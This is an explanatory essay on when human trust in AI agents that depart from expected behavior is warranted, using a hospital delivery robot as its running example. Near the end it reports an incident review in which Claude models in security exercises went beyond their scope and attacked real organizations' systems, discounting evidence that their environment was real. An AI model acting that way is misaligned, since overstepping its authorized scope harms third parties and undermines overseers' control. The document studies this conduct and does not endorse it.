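# Warranted and unwarranted trust when an AI system departs from expected behavior

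## What does it mean to trust a machine, and when has it departed from what was expected?

Researchers in human-factors psychology, robotics and philosophy ask when people let a machine act for them, what they believe about the machine when they do, and whether that belief is warranted. These questions are especially pressing for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions, in software or through a robot, rather than only giving advice. An agent finds its own way to a goal, so it sometimes does something its overseer did not predict. The overseer is the person who can watch the agent, stop it or let it continue, and who bears some of the risk. The unpredicted action is a departure, whether it turns out to be a better plan, a harmless detour or a failure. The overseer often does not yet know which it is when she has to decide whether to stop the agent.

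Suppose a hospital has a wheeled robot that carries medicine from the basement pharmacy to a ward on the fourth floor. It has made the six-minute trip by the main corridor several hundred times. One afternoon, while carrying antibiotics for a patient whose next dose is nearly due, the robot turns off the main corridor into a service passage. A supervisor sees the turn on her screen and can stop the robot, but she has no idea why it turned. If she stops it and the detour was sensible, somebody has to fetch the medicine and the dose arrives late. If she lets it go and something is wrong, the medicine may end up behind a locked door, and she will be held responsible.

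### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" could mean at least three things in this scene. Trust in the strict sense is the supervisor's belief that the robot will keep its contract (the standard she holds it to, written or not), together with her willingness to bear the harm if it does not. Reliance is her act of leaving the button alone. Trustworthiness is the robot's actual capacity to keep that contract in these conditions.

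Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. On a short-staffed night the supervisor may think the robot is a menace but rely on it anyway because no porter is free. On another day she may trust it and still stop it, because hospital rules require a human escort for anything that leaves the main corridor. Staff may trust a robot with worn-out brakes because nobody has told them about the problem, and a nervous newcomer may keep stopping a robot that works well. People also misjudge each other's trustworthiness. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified.

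The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior comes from the human-factors researchers Lee and See, and experiments support it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who take health questions to chatbots, cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how far people rely on an AI system but not how far they trust it. People can even rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) examined how students judge answers from AI systems and from teaching staff, and found that they relied more on the AI even though they doubted it and found the staff more credible. Their trust depended on credibility, but social factors shaped how much they relied on each source.

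So a log of the supervisor approving 300 detours shows that she relied on the robot, but not that she trusted it, and still less that it was trustworthy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns against substituting one of these for another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a person may go along with a system simply because it agrees with her, without having assessed it.

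Trust also requires perceived risk. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) make this a precondition, so the person who trusts must see some outcome as both undesirable and possible. If the robot is rolling through a closed wing with an empty tray, the supervisor can ignore it without trusting it, because nothing she cares about can go wrong. If she thinks it cannot fail, she is taking it for granted rather than trusting it. And if she does not know that the drug on the tray spoils at room temperature, she runs that risk without trusting the robot to avoid it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that research asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

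*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) built risk into an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round they could watch the robot, with the option of stopping it, or look away and label images for an extra 100 points. If the robot failed while they were looking away, they lost 200 points. A supervisor can make herself vulnerable here in two ways, by not watching or by watching, seeing something odd and not intervening. The hospital supervisor has already seen something odd, so only the second applies to her.

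### Two models of one task

A robot in good working order can still surprise people, and robot planning research explains this with two models of the task. A model lists the facts that can hold in the world, the available actions (with the conditions, effects and cost of each), the starting state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total cost. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) separates the model the robot plans with from the model the human has of the robot. The two models can yield different best plans even if they differ in only one fact.

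Suppose a cleaning crew has closed part of the hospital's main corridor and entered the closure in the building system, which updates the robot's map but not the supervisor's screen. In the supervisor's model, the corridor takes 6 minutes and the service passage takes 11. The robot's model has the same time for the passage but 15 minutes for the corridor, because it includes the wait at the closure.

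Planning researchers measure the resulting surprise with an explicability score. Zahedi and colleagues write it as

EX(plan) = −distance(expected plan, plan)

A plan scores 0 if it is exactly what the person expected, and its score falls as its distance from the expected plan grows. Any sensible measure of difference between plans can serve as the distance. A common choice is extra cost in the human's model, which here means extra minutes as the supervisor would count them. The usual corridor scores −(6 − 6) = 0 and the detour scores −(11 − 6) = −5.

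| Route | Minutes, supervisor's model | Minutes, robot's model | EX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Service passage | 11 | 11 | −5 |

The third column doesn't affect the score. The detour is four minutes faster but still scores −5.

When a person would accept several plans, the general version of the formula in Sreedharan and colleagues' book measures from the nearest one. The score also has no lower limit. If the supervisor believes that the robot cannot open the door to the service passage, the detour does not reach the ward in her model, so its cost there and her surprise are both infinite.

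The answer also depends on how distance is measured. One measure in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) compares only which actions two plans contain. It subtracts from one the ratio of shared actions to distinct actions across both plans. If each hospital route has four actions and the routes differ only in which passage the robot takes, they share three of five distinct actions, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. This measure ignores the order of actions, which matters to people. A car that changes lanes and then signals is at distance zero from a car that signals first, because both perform the same actions, but only signaling first makes sense to other drivers. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combined three distances and fitted them to the judgments of 20 licensed drivers, who marked each action of a simulated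 car as explicable or not.

### A low score is not a bad mark

The score measures the gap between a plan and an expectation, so a score of −5 may reflect a wrong expectation rather than a bad plan. Kulkarni and colleagues describe an autonomous car that changes lanes with a sharp, precise movement. This may be the best move for a car that senses and steers better than a human driver, but a passenger may still find it reckless. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that avoids the obvious straight path because its protruding arm might hit a wall.

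Zahedi and colleagues' experiment shows that people can trust a robot less when it plans correctly but behaves unexpectedly. Participants saw a map that differed from the robot's, and the robot's map was correct. One group supervised a robot that always took its own best route, and by the last round their average trust was about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another group's robot took the routes they expected while trust was low and its own best routes once trust had grown, and their average was 0.74.

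But the human is sometimes right. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a delivery robot whose most efficient plan put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People scored such plans poorly, with good reason, because the cup could tip over onto the device. They preferred less efficient plans that took separate trips. So a low score can reflect either something the person overlooked or a flaw in the plan.

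A perfect score doesn't show that trust is warranted either. If the hospital robot had stayed in the main corridor, it would have received the perfect score of 0 but waited nine minutes behind the cleaning crew while carrying antibiotics. A system can also score well by conforming to an expectation that its designers know is false. Kulkarni and colleagues mention this possibility as a form of deception.

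### Three causes of surprise

The cleaning crew is a benign explanation, but the supervisor cannot see the crew. She knows only about the turn and the five extra minutes, which also fit at least two other explanations.

In the happy version, the system has information that the overseer lacks. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) points out that a person who knows less than the agent may be unable to agree that a plan is good, even when it is the best the agent can do. Better reasoning can have the same effect as better information. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) notes that a human and an AI system may share the same facts and still reach different decisions, because people are limited in how well they can work through complex problems. For example, the robot might have found a quick route through the service lifts that anyone could have found with a floor plan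 and an hour.

Alternatively, the system has made a mistake. A smear on the robot's sensor registers as an obstacle, or its map still includes a closure that ended yesterday. The robot then plans flawlessly around a barrier that does not exist. Much of the planning research excludes this case by assuming that the robot's model is correct. Zahedi and colleagues state this assumption and say that when the model may be wrong, the robot should allow for the chance of failing while nobody watches. But an overseer needs to find out whether the model is correct, which involves comparing her own model, the robot's model and the actual hospital. The explicability score only compares a plan with her model, so it does not measure whether the plan fits the hospital.

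The remaining possibility is that the system pursues a different goal. Imagine that a technician, after complaints about near-collisions, set the route software to minimize encounters with people. The sensors work and the map is current, but the robot now avoids busy corridors even when a patient is waiting. It is doing what the technician specified, which is not what the hospital wanted. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats faulty objectives of this kind as a mismatch with what the user believed the agent would do. *Goal Alignment* (2023) takes a similar approach and tries to infer the expectations behind a person's instructions, which a plan can fail to meet even when it follows the instructions.

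These causes call for different responses. If the robot has better information, stopping it only delays the dose. If its sensor is dirty, stopping it may help, and cleaning the sensor will fix the problem. If its goal is wrong, stopping it saves one delivery, but the robot will make the same choice tomorrow even with clean sensors. The causes can also combine. The corridor may be closed and the robot's goal may also be wrong, in which case the detour is right this time only by coincidence.

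### Can anyone trust a robot at all?

Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of someone who relies on an alarm clock and may be disappointed when it breaks, but has not been betrayed. For Baier, the difference is that when we trust people we count on their goodwill, which a clock does not have. Her critics reply that we trust strangers to behave decently without assuming that they wish us well, and that a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

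Some writers apply Baier's distinction to AI and call trust in a machine a category mistake. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues review this view in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) and add that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see AI systems as human-like. Durán and Pozzi survey the wider debate, in which writers treat trust as reliance plus some "extra factor" but disagree about what that factor is. Ryan and Hatherley hold that AI systems cannot supply it. Bryson thinks that we should not want them to, because developers could then shift blame onto their products. On the other side, Ferrario and colleagues say that trust begins when a person relies on a system without continuing to check it, though it is unclear whether this is more than reliance. Nickel holds that a doctor can give an AI system discretion while its makers carry the moral obligation, and Sutrop argues that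 trust in AI is really trust in those makers. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" for the practical reason that people attribute intentions to AI systems, whether or not the systems have any.

From here on, "trust" has the thin sense it had in the hospital case, a belief that the system will keep its contract plus a willingness to bear the harm if it does not. It does not imply that the machine has goodwill or can betray anyone. "Reliance" means the observable act of letting the system proceed, a narrower meaning than many of these philosophers give it. Readers who side with Baier can substitute "confidence" for "trust" with little loss of meaning. Bryson's worry applies under either word, because the people who built, configured and supervised the robot still have to answer for it if the antibiotics do not arrive.

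## What exactly has the machine been trusted to do?

The hospital supervisor may trust the delivery robot to find the fourth floor but not to share a lift with a patient on a trolley. Asking whether she trusts it is therefore incomplete without specifying the task. Philosophers use the term "contractual trust" for trusting someone to do a particular thing, as in "Tasha trusts Marvin to lock the door". Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, distinguishes it from trusting a person in general. A baby may trust its parents, but it cannot yet trust them to feed it later, because it cannot form that thought. Someone may consider a colleague thoroughly trustworthy at work but still not trust him to collect her children from school.

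### Promises, leftovers and house plants

The philosopher Katherine Hawley gave an influential account of contractual trust in 2014. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Her account does not require goodwill, which Baier thought essential. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the account with a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work because he is a bad judge of quantities. You can plan your own lunch around his leftovers, but he never committed to feeding you. You rely on him without trusting him, so you have no complaint if he one day brings only enough for himself.

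Hawley understands commitment very broadly. It can be explicit or implied, weighty or trivial, and people can acquire one simply by taking on a role. But without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. She imagines two armed strangers who meet in the desert outside a Wild West town, where everyone knows that no rules hold. If one shoots the other, he shows many vices, but he isn't untrustworthy, because nobody there has committed to sparing anyone. Each stranger can still try to predict what the other will do without trusting or distrusting him.

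Hawley's definition makes reliance a part of trust, and Tallant thinks it gets some ordinary cases wrong. Ethel is going on holiday, and Alice, a reliable friend, promises to water her plants. Ethel then accepts the same offer from Alistair, who has been having personal problems and could use a reason to leave the house. Ethel knows about Alice's commitment but does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts Alice, though she plainly doesn't. Tallant therefore adds to the definition of distrust that the person does not rely on the other party because she doubts they will deliver. In his version, a person can trust someone without relying on them, as long as she believes they would deliver if asked. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, goes further and rejects the idea that trust is a form of reliance.

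Tallant's repair accounts for the hospital supervisor who trusts the robot but stops it because the rules require an escort. She differs from someone who distrusts the robot only in her reason for stopping it.

### A contract with a machine

Jacovi and colleagues took the idea of contractual trust from Hawley and Tallant and applied it to AI. They hold that all trust between people and AI systems is trust in some contract, and that any discussion of such trust has to make the contract explicit.

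The contract researchers usually have in mind is that a model will be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit-scoring model is right about 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 10% of applicants with short ones, and that the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is (90 + 10) / 2 = 50%, no better than a coin toss, so trusting it for every applicant seems absurd. But a loan officer who knows the pattern can trust it under a narrower contract, that it will usually be correct about applicants with long histories, and ignore it for the rest.

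The contract should also specify context. A medical classifier may do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with rare features, even though the instruction "classify the sample correctly" covers both. Likewise, "deliver within 12 minutes" is a different commitment during a fire alarm than on an ordinary day.

Trusting a system in general then means trusting it to keep several contracts, each of which needs its own evidence. Jacovi and colleagues suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of possible contracts, such as human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and fairness. A supervisor with excellent evidence that the robot arrives on time can't infer from it who can see the robot's camera footage of patients.

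Hawley's own examples cast doubt on the idea of contractual trust in machines. People who say they trust a shelf to hold their books are merely relying on it, because they don't believe the shelf has undertaken to hold them and don't blame it when it falls off the wall. A delivery robot can't promise anything either. If trust requires a commitment and machines make none, then contractual trust in a machine looks like mere reliance too.

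Jacovi and colleagues place the obligation on the developer. They favor the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer must carry out a prior or expected agreement, even if only a social one. Although the contract is about the machine, the people who made the machine are the ones who can be held to it.

This reply seems right, but it also applies to the shelf. A manufacturer who sells a shelf as fit for 20 kilograms has made a commitment about it, so a buyer who loads it with books is trusting the manufacturer's word. Contractual trust therefore doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary products.

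A more practical difficulty is that the supervisor may believe in a commitment that nobody made. Perhaps the manufacturer promised that the robot would reach its destination without hitting anyone, the purchasing office took this to mean it would arrive on time, and the technician who adjusted the route software promised nothing. Hawley's definition requires only a belief in a commitment, so the supervisor can trust the robot to put urgent patients first even though no developer, vendor or colleague promised that it would. She finds this out when the dose is late and everyone checks what they agreed to. An explicit contract at least lets her check beforehand who has promised what.

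### Kept, breached or not covered

Suppose the hospital had written its contract down. The robot must take the medicine to the ward named on the order, arrive within 12 minutes, keep its drawer locked on the way and stay out of isolation areas.

The robot's 11-minute detour around the cleaning crew surprised the supervisor but met every term of the contract. The route she expected would have taken 15 minutes and broken the time limit, so the robot would have breached the contract by doing exactly what she predicted.

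In a second version of the building, the quickest way around the cleaning crew runs through an isolation ward. The robot takes it and arrives in 9 minutes with its drawer locked. This is a breach, even though the robot arrives early. But when the robot turns, the supervisor's screen shows the same thing in both versions, a dot leaving the main corridor.

In a third version, the robot takes the service passage, comes to a heavy fire door and asks a passing visitor to hold it open. The written contract has no term about visitors.

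| What the robot does | Did the supervisor expect it? | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in the main corridor, arrives after 15 minutes | Yes | Breached |
| Takes the service passage, arrives after 11 minutes | No | Kept |
| Cuts through an isolation ward, arrives after 9 minutes | No | Breached |
| Asks a visitor to hold a fire door | No | No written term |

Hawley's broad notion of commitment helps with the visitor. Hospitals owe their visitors some care even if nobody writes it into a robot's instructions, and a hospital still has that duty when it puts a robot to work in its corridors. If the visitor is a frail man of eighty, the request breaches this implied commitment. If he is a healthy student who doesn't mind, there may be no commitment at stake, in which case neither trust nor distrust applies on Hawley's account. The supervisor can still ask what is likely to happen and whether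 it would be bad, but it makes no sense to ask whether the robot is keeping a commitment.

The hospital could try to close such gaps by writing more terms, but the supervisor can't list actions she doesn't foresee. How she words the terms matters more than how many she writes. "Use the main corridor" makes every detour a breach, even a sensible one, while "Get the medicine there" permits nearly everything, including a route through the isolation ward. A contract that specifies the result and a few limits allows a better plan while still ruling some plans out.

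### The contract in the overseer's head

Most overseers never write any of this down. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, describe what they use instead. Each person has her own idea of how the task should ideally go. It may come from how she would do the task herself, from watching experienced colleagues or from the customs of the place, and she draws the contract from it. Separately, she holds several guesses about how the robot actually works, some likelier than others. The more probable she thinks it is that the robot will keep the contract, the more she trusts it, and she gets that probability by adding up over her guesses:

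P(contract kept) = Σ P(kept if the guess is true) × P(guess is true)

The supervisor might reason like this just after the turn, taking the 12-minute limit as her contract. The numbers are invented.

| Her guess | Probability of the guess | Chance of arriving in time if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has detected a real obstruction | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Its sensor is faulty | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
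| Someone has set it to avoid crowds | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The sum is 0.76. Then a porter calls to say the corridor looks clear from where he is standing. The supervisor now gives a real obstruction a probability of 0.3 and a faulty sensor 0.6, and the sum drops to about 0.6. The robot has not changed, and the cleaning crew may be around the corner, out of the porter's sight. Zahedi and colleagues model people as updating their guesses this way, by the rules of probability, and call trust appropriate when the person's figure equals the robot's actual chance of keeping the contract.

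The contract comes from the person's own idea of the task, so it can include her mistakes. A supervisor who has walked the main corridor for twenty years may have "by the main corridor" in her contract without ever having thought about it. The detour then breaches her contract, and she loses trust in a robot that did what the hospital wanted.

Her expectations can concern the robot's performance, process or purpose, a distinction Zahedi and colleagues take from Lee and See. Performance is whether the robot can do the job. Process is how closely its method matches the one the person would want. Purpose is whose goal it serves. The hospital robot falls short on performance when its sensor is dirty. Under the technician's crowd-avoidance setting, it may perform perfectly and still fall short on purpose.

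### The robot that moved the red blocks

To test the framework, Zahedi and colleagues recruited 123 people online and asked them to imagine that they were buying technology for a company and that their standing at work depended on the advice they gave the chief executive about a robot. Participants read about a task, answered a fifteen-item questionnaire on their trust in the robot, watched one video of the robot at work and answered the questionnaire again. Each of the three scenarios had a good and a bad version of the video.

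In the performance scenario, the robot had to lift a heavy purple block onto a red one, and it either did so or gave up. In the purpose scenario, two people were racing to stack blocks. The participant wanted the robot to help a friend win, and it helped either the friend or the friend's rival.

The process scenario is the closest to a departure from expected behavior. The robot had to put a purple block into a bowl, and there were two purple blocks on the table, one under some red blocks. Participants had read that the robot should always complete its task in the easiest way. In the good version it used the accessible purple block, while in the bad version it moved the red blocks aside and put the purple block underneath in the bowl.

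Trust rose after all the good videos, fell sharply after the failed lift, and rose after the needless detour with the red blocks. After the detour, participants rated the robot's performance about 1.2 standard deviations higher than before they had seen it work, and its purpose about 0.5 higher. Their rating of its process rose by only 0.1, which was not statistically significant. So participants noticed that the method was poor, or at least gave it no credit. But they trusted the robot more overall, even though it had violated an instruction they had read a few minutes earlier.

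This may have a less striking explanation. Participants filled in the first questionnaire before they had seen the robot do anything, so the video was also their first evidence that it could pick up a block. A participant might well think "it is clumsy, but it works" and raise her rating. The groups were also small, with 21 people watching the detour. The purpose scenario is another reason for caution, because trust should fall sharply when a robot helps a rival, yet among the 18 people who saw this, the drop was not significant. Participants also had nothing to lose, and Jacovi and colleagues would doubt that people can show trust when they have nothing at risk.

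The result also seems to conflict with the same group's ten-round experiment, in which participants put less trust in the robot that took unexpected routes. Perhaps people forgave an odd method in a single video that ended well but minded it more when they had to keep supervising the robot with points at stake, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### Ranked promises in a fighter jet

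The participants in the block study seem to have ranked the terms of the contract for themselves, putting reaching the goal above doing it neatly. The engineers of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System wrote their ranking down. The Air Force began fielding the system on its F-16 fighters in 2014 to keep pilots who misjudge a dive or pass out in a hard turn from flying into the ground. The system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When it calculates that only an immediate recovery will clear the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and gives control back. A conscious pilot can override it.

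The system has three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collision.

Avoiding collisions comes last among the collision avoidance system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. If the system pulled up whenever the ground came near, it would spoil their training and their attack runs, and they would switch it off, so it would prevent no collisions. It therefore waits until after an alert pilot would normally have acted. Because of this ranking, the system will not prevent every crash, and a pilot who trusts it to do so is expecting something its engineers never promised.

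The ranking also helps classify the system's unexpected behavior. If the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft pulls itself out of a dive, it meets all three requirements. If it pulls up while a pilot is making a low pass under full control, it violates the second, even though nobody gets hurt. If its position data are too poor for a safe maneuver, doing nothing meets the first requirement but not the third. An unranked list would not show which of those two should take priority.

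In a 2016 paper, Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues reported what the system's test pilots thought of it. The pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recovery maneuvers that resembled what a pilot would choose to do, and on training that let them see and verify that the system was reliable. Evidently they wanted more than a system that saved the aircraft. They also wanted it not to intervene the rest of the time, which is almost exactly the second requirement, and they cared about how it flew, which is process in Lee and See's sense. People who watched a robot arm move blocks on a screen could overlook a clumsy method, but a pilot is aboard the aircraft when the system pulls it up.

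The contract also settles whether the machine may act, which the hospital supervisor has to decide on the spot. She has perhaps half a minute to think about the robot's turn. A pilot in a dive has a second or two, and an unconscious pilot can't decide at all, so the Air Force had to decide in advance that the machine may take a whole class of actions without asking.

### Written rules for agents that do everything

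The engineers of the collision avoidance system had to write a contract for only one task. A general-purpose AI agent may book a flight and then edit a database. Its developer can't list all its tasks, let alone rank the requirements for each, so the published rules deal mostly with whose instructions the agent should follow and what it should do when those instructions don't cover a situation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and neither developers nor users can override them. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from developers who build on its models, then those from users, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. Text the agent encounters while working, such as the contents of a web page, has no authority unless a legitimate instruction grants it some. A hospital robot following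 these rules would carry out the pharmacy's order and ignore a handwritten note on the wall that tells all robots to report to the loading dock.

The order of authority settles conflicts between instructions, but gaps in instructions are harder to handle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. No instruction forbade this, but OpenAI counts it as pursuing the wrong objective, since the assistant is supposed to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. The assistant should work out which of its actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, ask when that seems necessary, and take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email. On longer jobs, it should keep to a scope agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue and the side effects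 the user will accept. In a 2026 account of its approach to the document, OpenAI says it wants agents to fill in missing details by themselves while carefully controlling their side effects in the real world.

If two root rules conflict, the default is to do nothing. That is sensible for deleting files, but it would work less well in the hospital, because a robot that stops in the corridor hasn't delivered the antibiotics.

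Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. It sets a few absolute limits and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight, but Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and expects the model to apply them to cases the document doesn't cover. On long autonomous jobs, Anthropic wants the model to avoid stopping needlessly, and to remember that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step.

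In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft requires Microsoft's AI to communicate in ways people can understand and never to resist correction or shutdown. It also requires the AI to treat any violation of the code as a failure, because Microsoft is worried that an AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. By that standard, a robot that cuts through the isolation ward to deliver the medicine has failed, even if it arrives early. Participants in the block study tended to judge differently, giving a robot credit for getting the block into the bowl even though it had ignored its instructions.

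The companies also differ on who is making the promise. Reuters reports that Microsoft declares its AI "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood for it, so customers can hold only the company to the contract. Anthropic's constitution describes the company as deeply uncertain whether Claude can have moral status, but a customer with a complaint will still take it to Anthropic.

None of these documents shows that a model keeps the contract. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training when it published the document. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the revised version for models in 2027 and beyond. OpenAI does train its models on the principles in the Model Spec, but the document states that its production models do not yet fully reflect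 them. Hawley wrote that "trustworthiness requires us to ensure that our commitments do not outstrip our actions". By that test, an overseer can use a published rule to decide what to check, but has no reason to stop checking while the models do not yet follow it reliably.

### When the stated context is false

A contract applies in a particular context, which somebody has to describe to the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines what happened when that description was wrong. Anthropic had been testing Claude models on security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a practice system. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and in four incidents they got into the systems of real organizations. The contract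 therefore contained a false statement about the context, and it never specified which systems were in scope, the term that would have mattered most.

Anthropic now regards the models' behavior in these exercises as misaligned. When it first disclosed three of the incidents, in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. That was close to saying that the people who set up the exercises, rather than the models, had broken the contract. By September it had looked more closely and found that the models had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real and had tended to interpret it in whatever way let them carry on. It faults them for biased reasoning about that evidence and for a reckless willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this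 could cause harm.

The revised judgment depends on an expectation that nobody wrote into the instructions, roughly that an agent should notice when its situation does not match the description and stop if other people could get hurt. That expectation seems fair. If someone told the hospital robot that the fourth floor was empty for a drill and that it did not need to slow down for people, a trustworthy robot would still brake for the first patient it met.

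Better instructions would have helped with some of the models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was in scope, because it was reachable from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so much of its failure came from a gap in its instructions. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model, an internal one, stopped as soon as it realized that its surroundings were real. That looks like the right behavior, but the model kept going in most of the reruns.

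Anthropic says that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that a model should behave properly even when such protections fail. It has since built a simulation of the situation in which the task can be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for their behavior on a real network.

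## When is trust warranted, and is that the same as being accurate?

A written contract specifies what the hospital robot should do, but the supervisor may have good or bad reasons for trusting the robot to do it. She may have watched it find its way around several blocked corridors, or she may just like the map on its new touch screen. Researchers judge trust by what it depends on and by whether it is as strong as it should be. They often use the same words for both, which matters little until the robot does something unexpected.

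### What the trust depends on

Jacovi and colleagues call a person's trust warranted if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. If changing that ability, and nothing else, would change the person's trust, the trust is warranted. Otherwise it is unwarranted. The same test applies to distrust. A supervisor's distrust of a robot is warranted if it comes from the robot's failing brakes, but not if it comes from dislike of the robot's color.

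Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a system with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But the interface doesn't improve the predictions. If an engineer secretly damaged the model and left the interface unchanged, this user would still trust it. Jacovi and colleagues also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who found in 2018 that an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

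The definition suggests a test in which researchers measure a person's trust, change the system's actual trustworthiness, and measure the trust again. They can make the system worse, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

A hospital could try this on its supervisors. It would first ask them how likely the robot is to arrive within 12 minutes after leaving its usual route. A technician would then load a month-old map, so that the robot detours around closures that have ended, but leave its screen and voice the same. A few weeks later the hospital would ask the supervisors again. It should also question a second group whose robot nobody has altered, because trust may change in that time for other reasons.

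If the hospital asks again the next morning, before the robot has made any detours, nobody's answer will have changed. The supervisors' trust will look unwarranted when they have merely had no evidence to judge by. The hospital also can't load a bad map into a robot that is carrying real antibiotics, so it would have to simulate the deliveries, and people with nothing at stake may not be showing trust at all.

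Researchers often measure the wrong thing, too. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much of the research still asks people for a general rating of their trust, which is a poor measure of trust in a particular contract. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a typical experiment as altering the system's trustworthiness and then measuring how much people rely on it, which is different from how much they trust it.

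### How strong the trust should be

Calibration concerns the strength of the trust. Trust is calibrated when the probability a person assigns to the contract being kept equals the actual probability, which is the condition Zahedi and colleagues set for appropriate trust. A person who assigns too high a probability overtrusts the system, and one who assigns too low a probability undertrusts it. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

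On any one trip the robot either keeps the contract or doesn't, so the "actual probability" makes sense only for a group of similar cases. If a supervisor is calibrated, the robot keeps its contract on about 80% of the detours where she gives it an 80% chance of doing so. Whoever checks her calibration has to decide which cases belong together.

Lee and See describe two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a hospital's robots range from 50% to 99% reliable but a supervisor's trust in them ranges only from 85% to 90%, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely her trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, she can trust a robot to keep its drawer locked but distrust it in lifts. With high temporal specificity, she trusts it less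 while its battery is low and more once it has recharged.

### Three supervisors and two robots

Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted and calibrated trust as equivalent, and *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) interprets their definition the same way, so any trust that doesn't match trustworthiness counts as unwarranted. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish the two. They reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers had defined "appropriate", "calibrated" and "warranted" trust in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. In their scheme, trust is appropriate if the person's belief about the system's trustworthiness is correct, and warranted if the trustworthiness causes the trust. They expect most warranted trust to be appropriate, but they think trust can be appropriate without being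 warranted. For example, a shopper may trust an online shop because its website looks good, with no real evidence about the products. If the products happen to be as good as she thinks, her trust is appropriate but not warranted.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A hospital has two robots of the same model with identical screens. When robot A departs from its expected route, it keeps its contract 95% of the time. Robot B, which has older map software, does so only 60% of the time. Supervisor 1 has read the logs of past detours. Supervisor 2 relies on the screen, which shows a confident-looking blue line along whatever route the robot has chosen. Supervisor 3 has also read the logs, but she was once blamed for a late delivery and has since lowered all her estimates of reliability.

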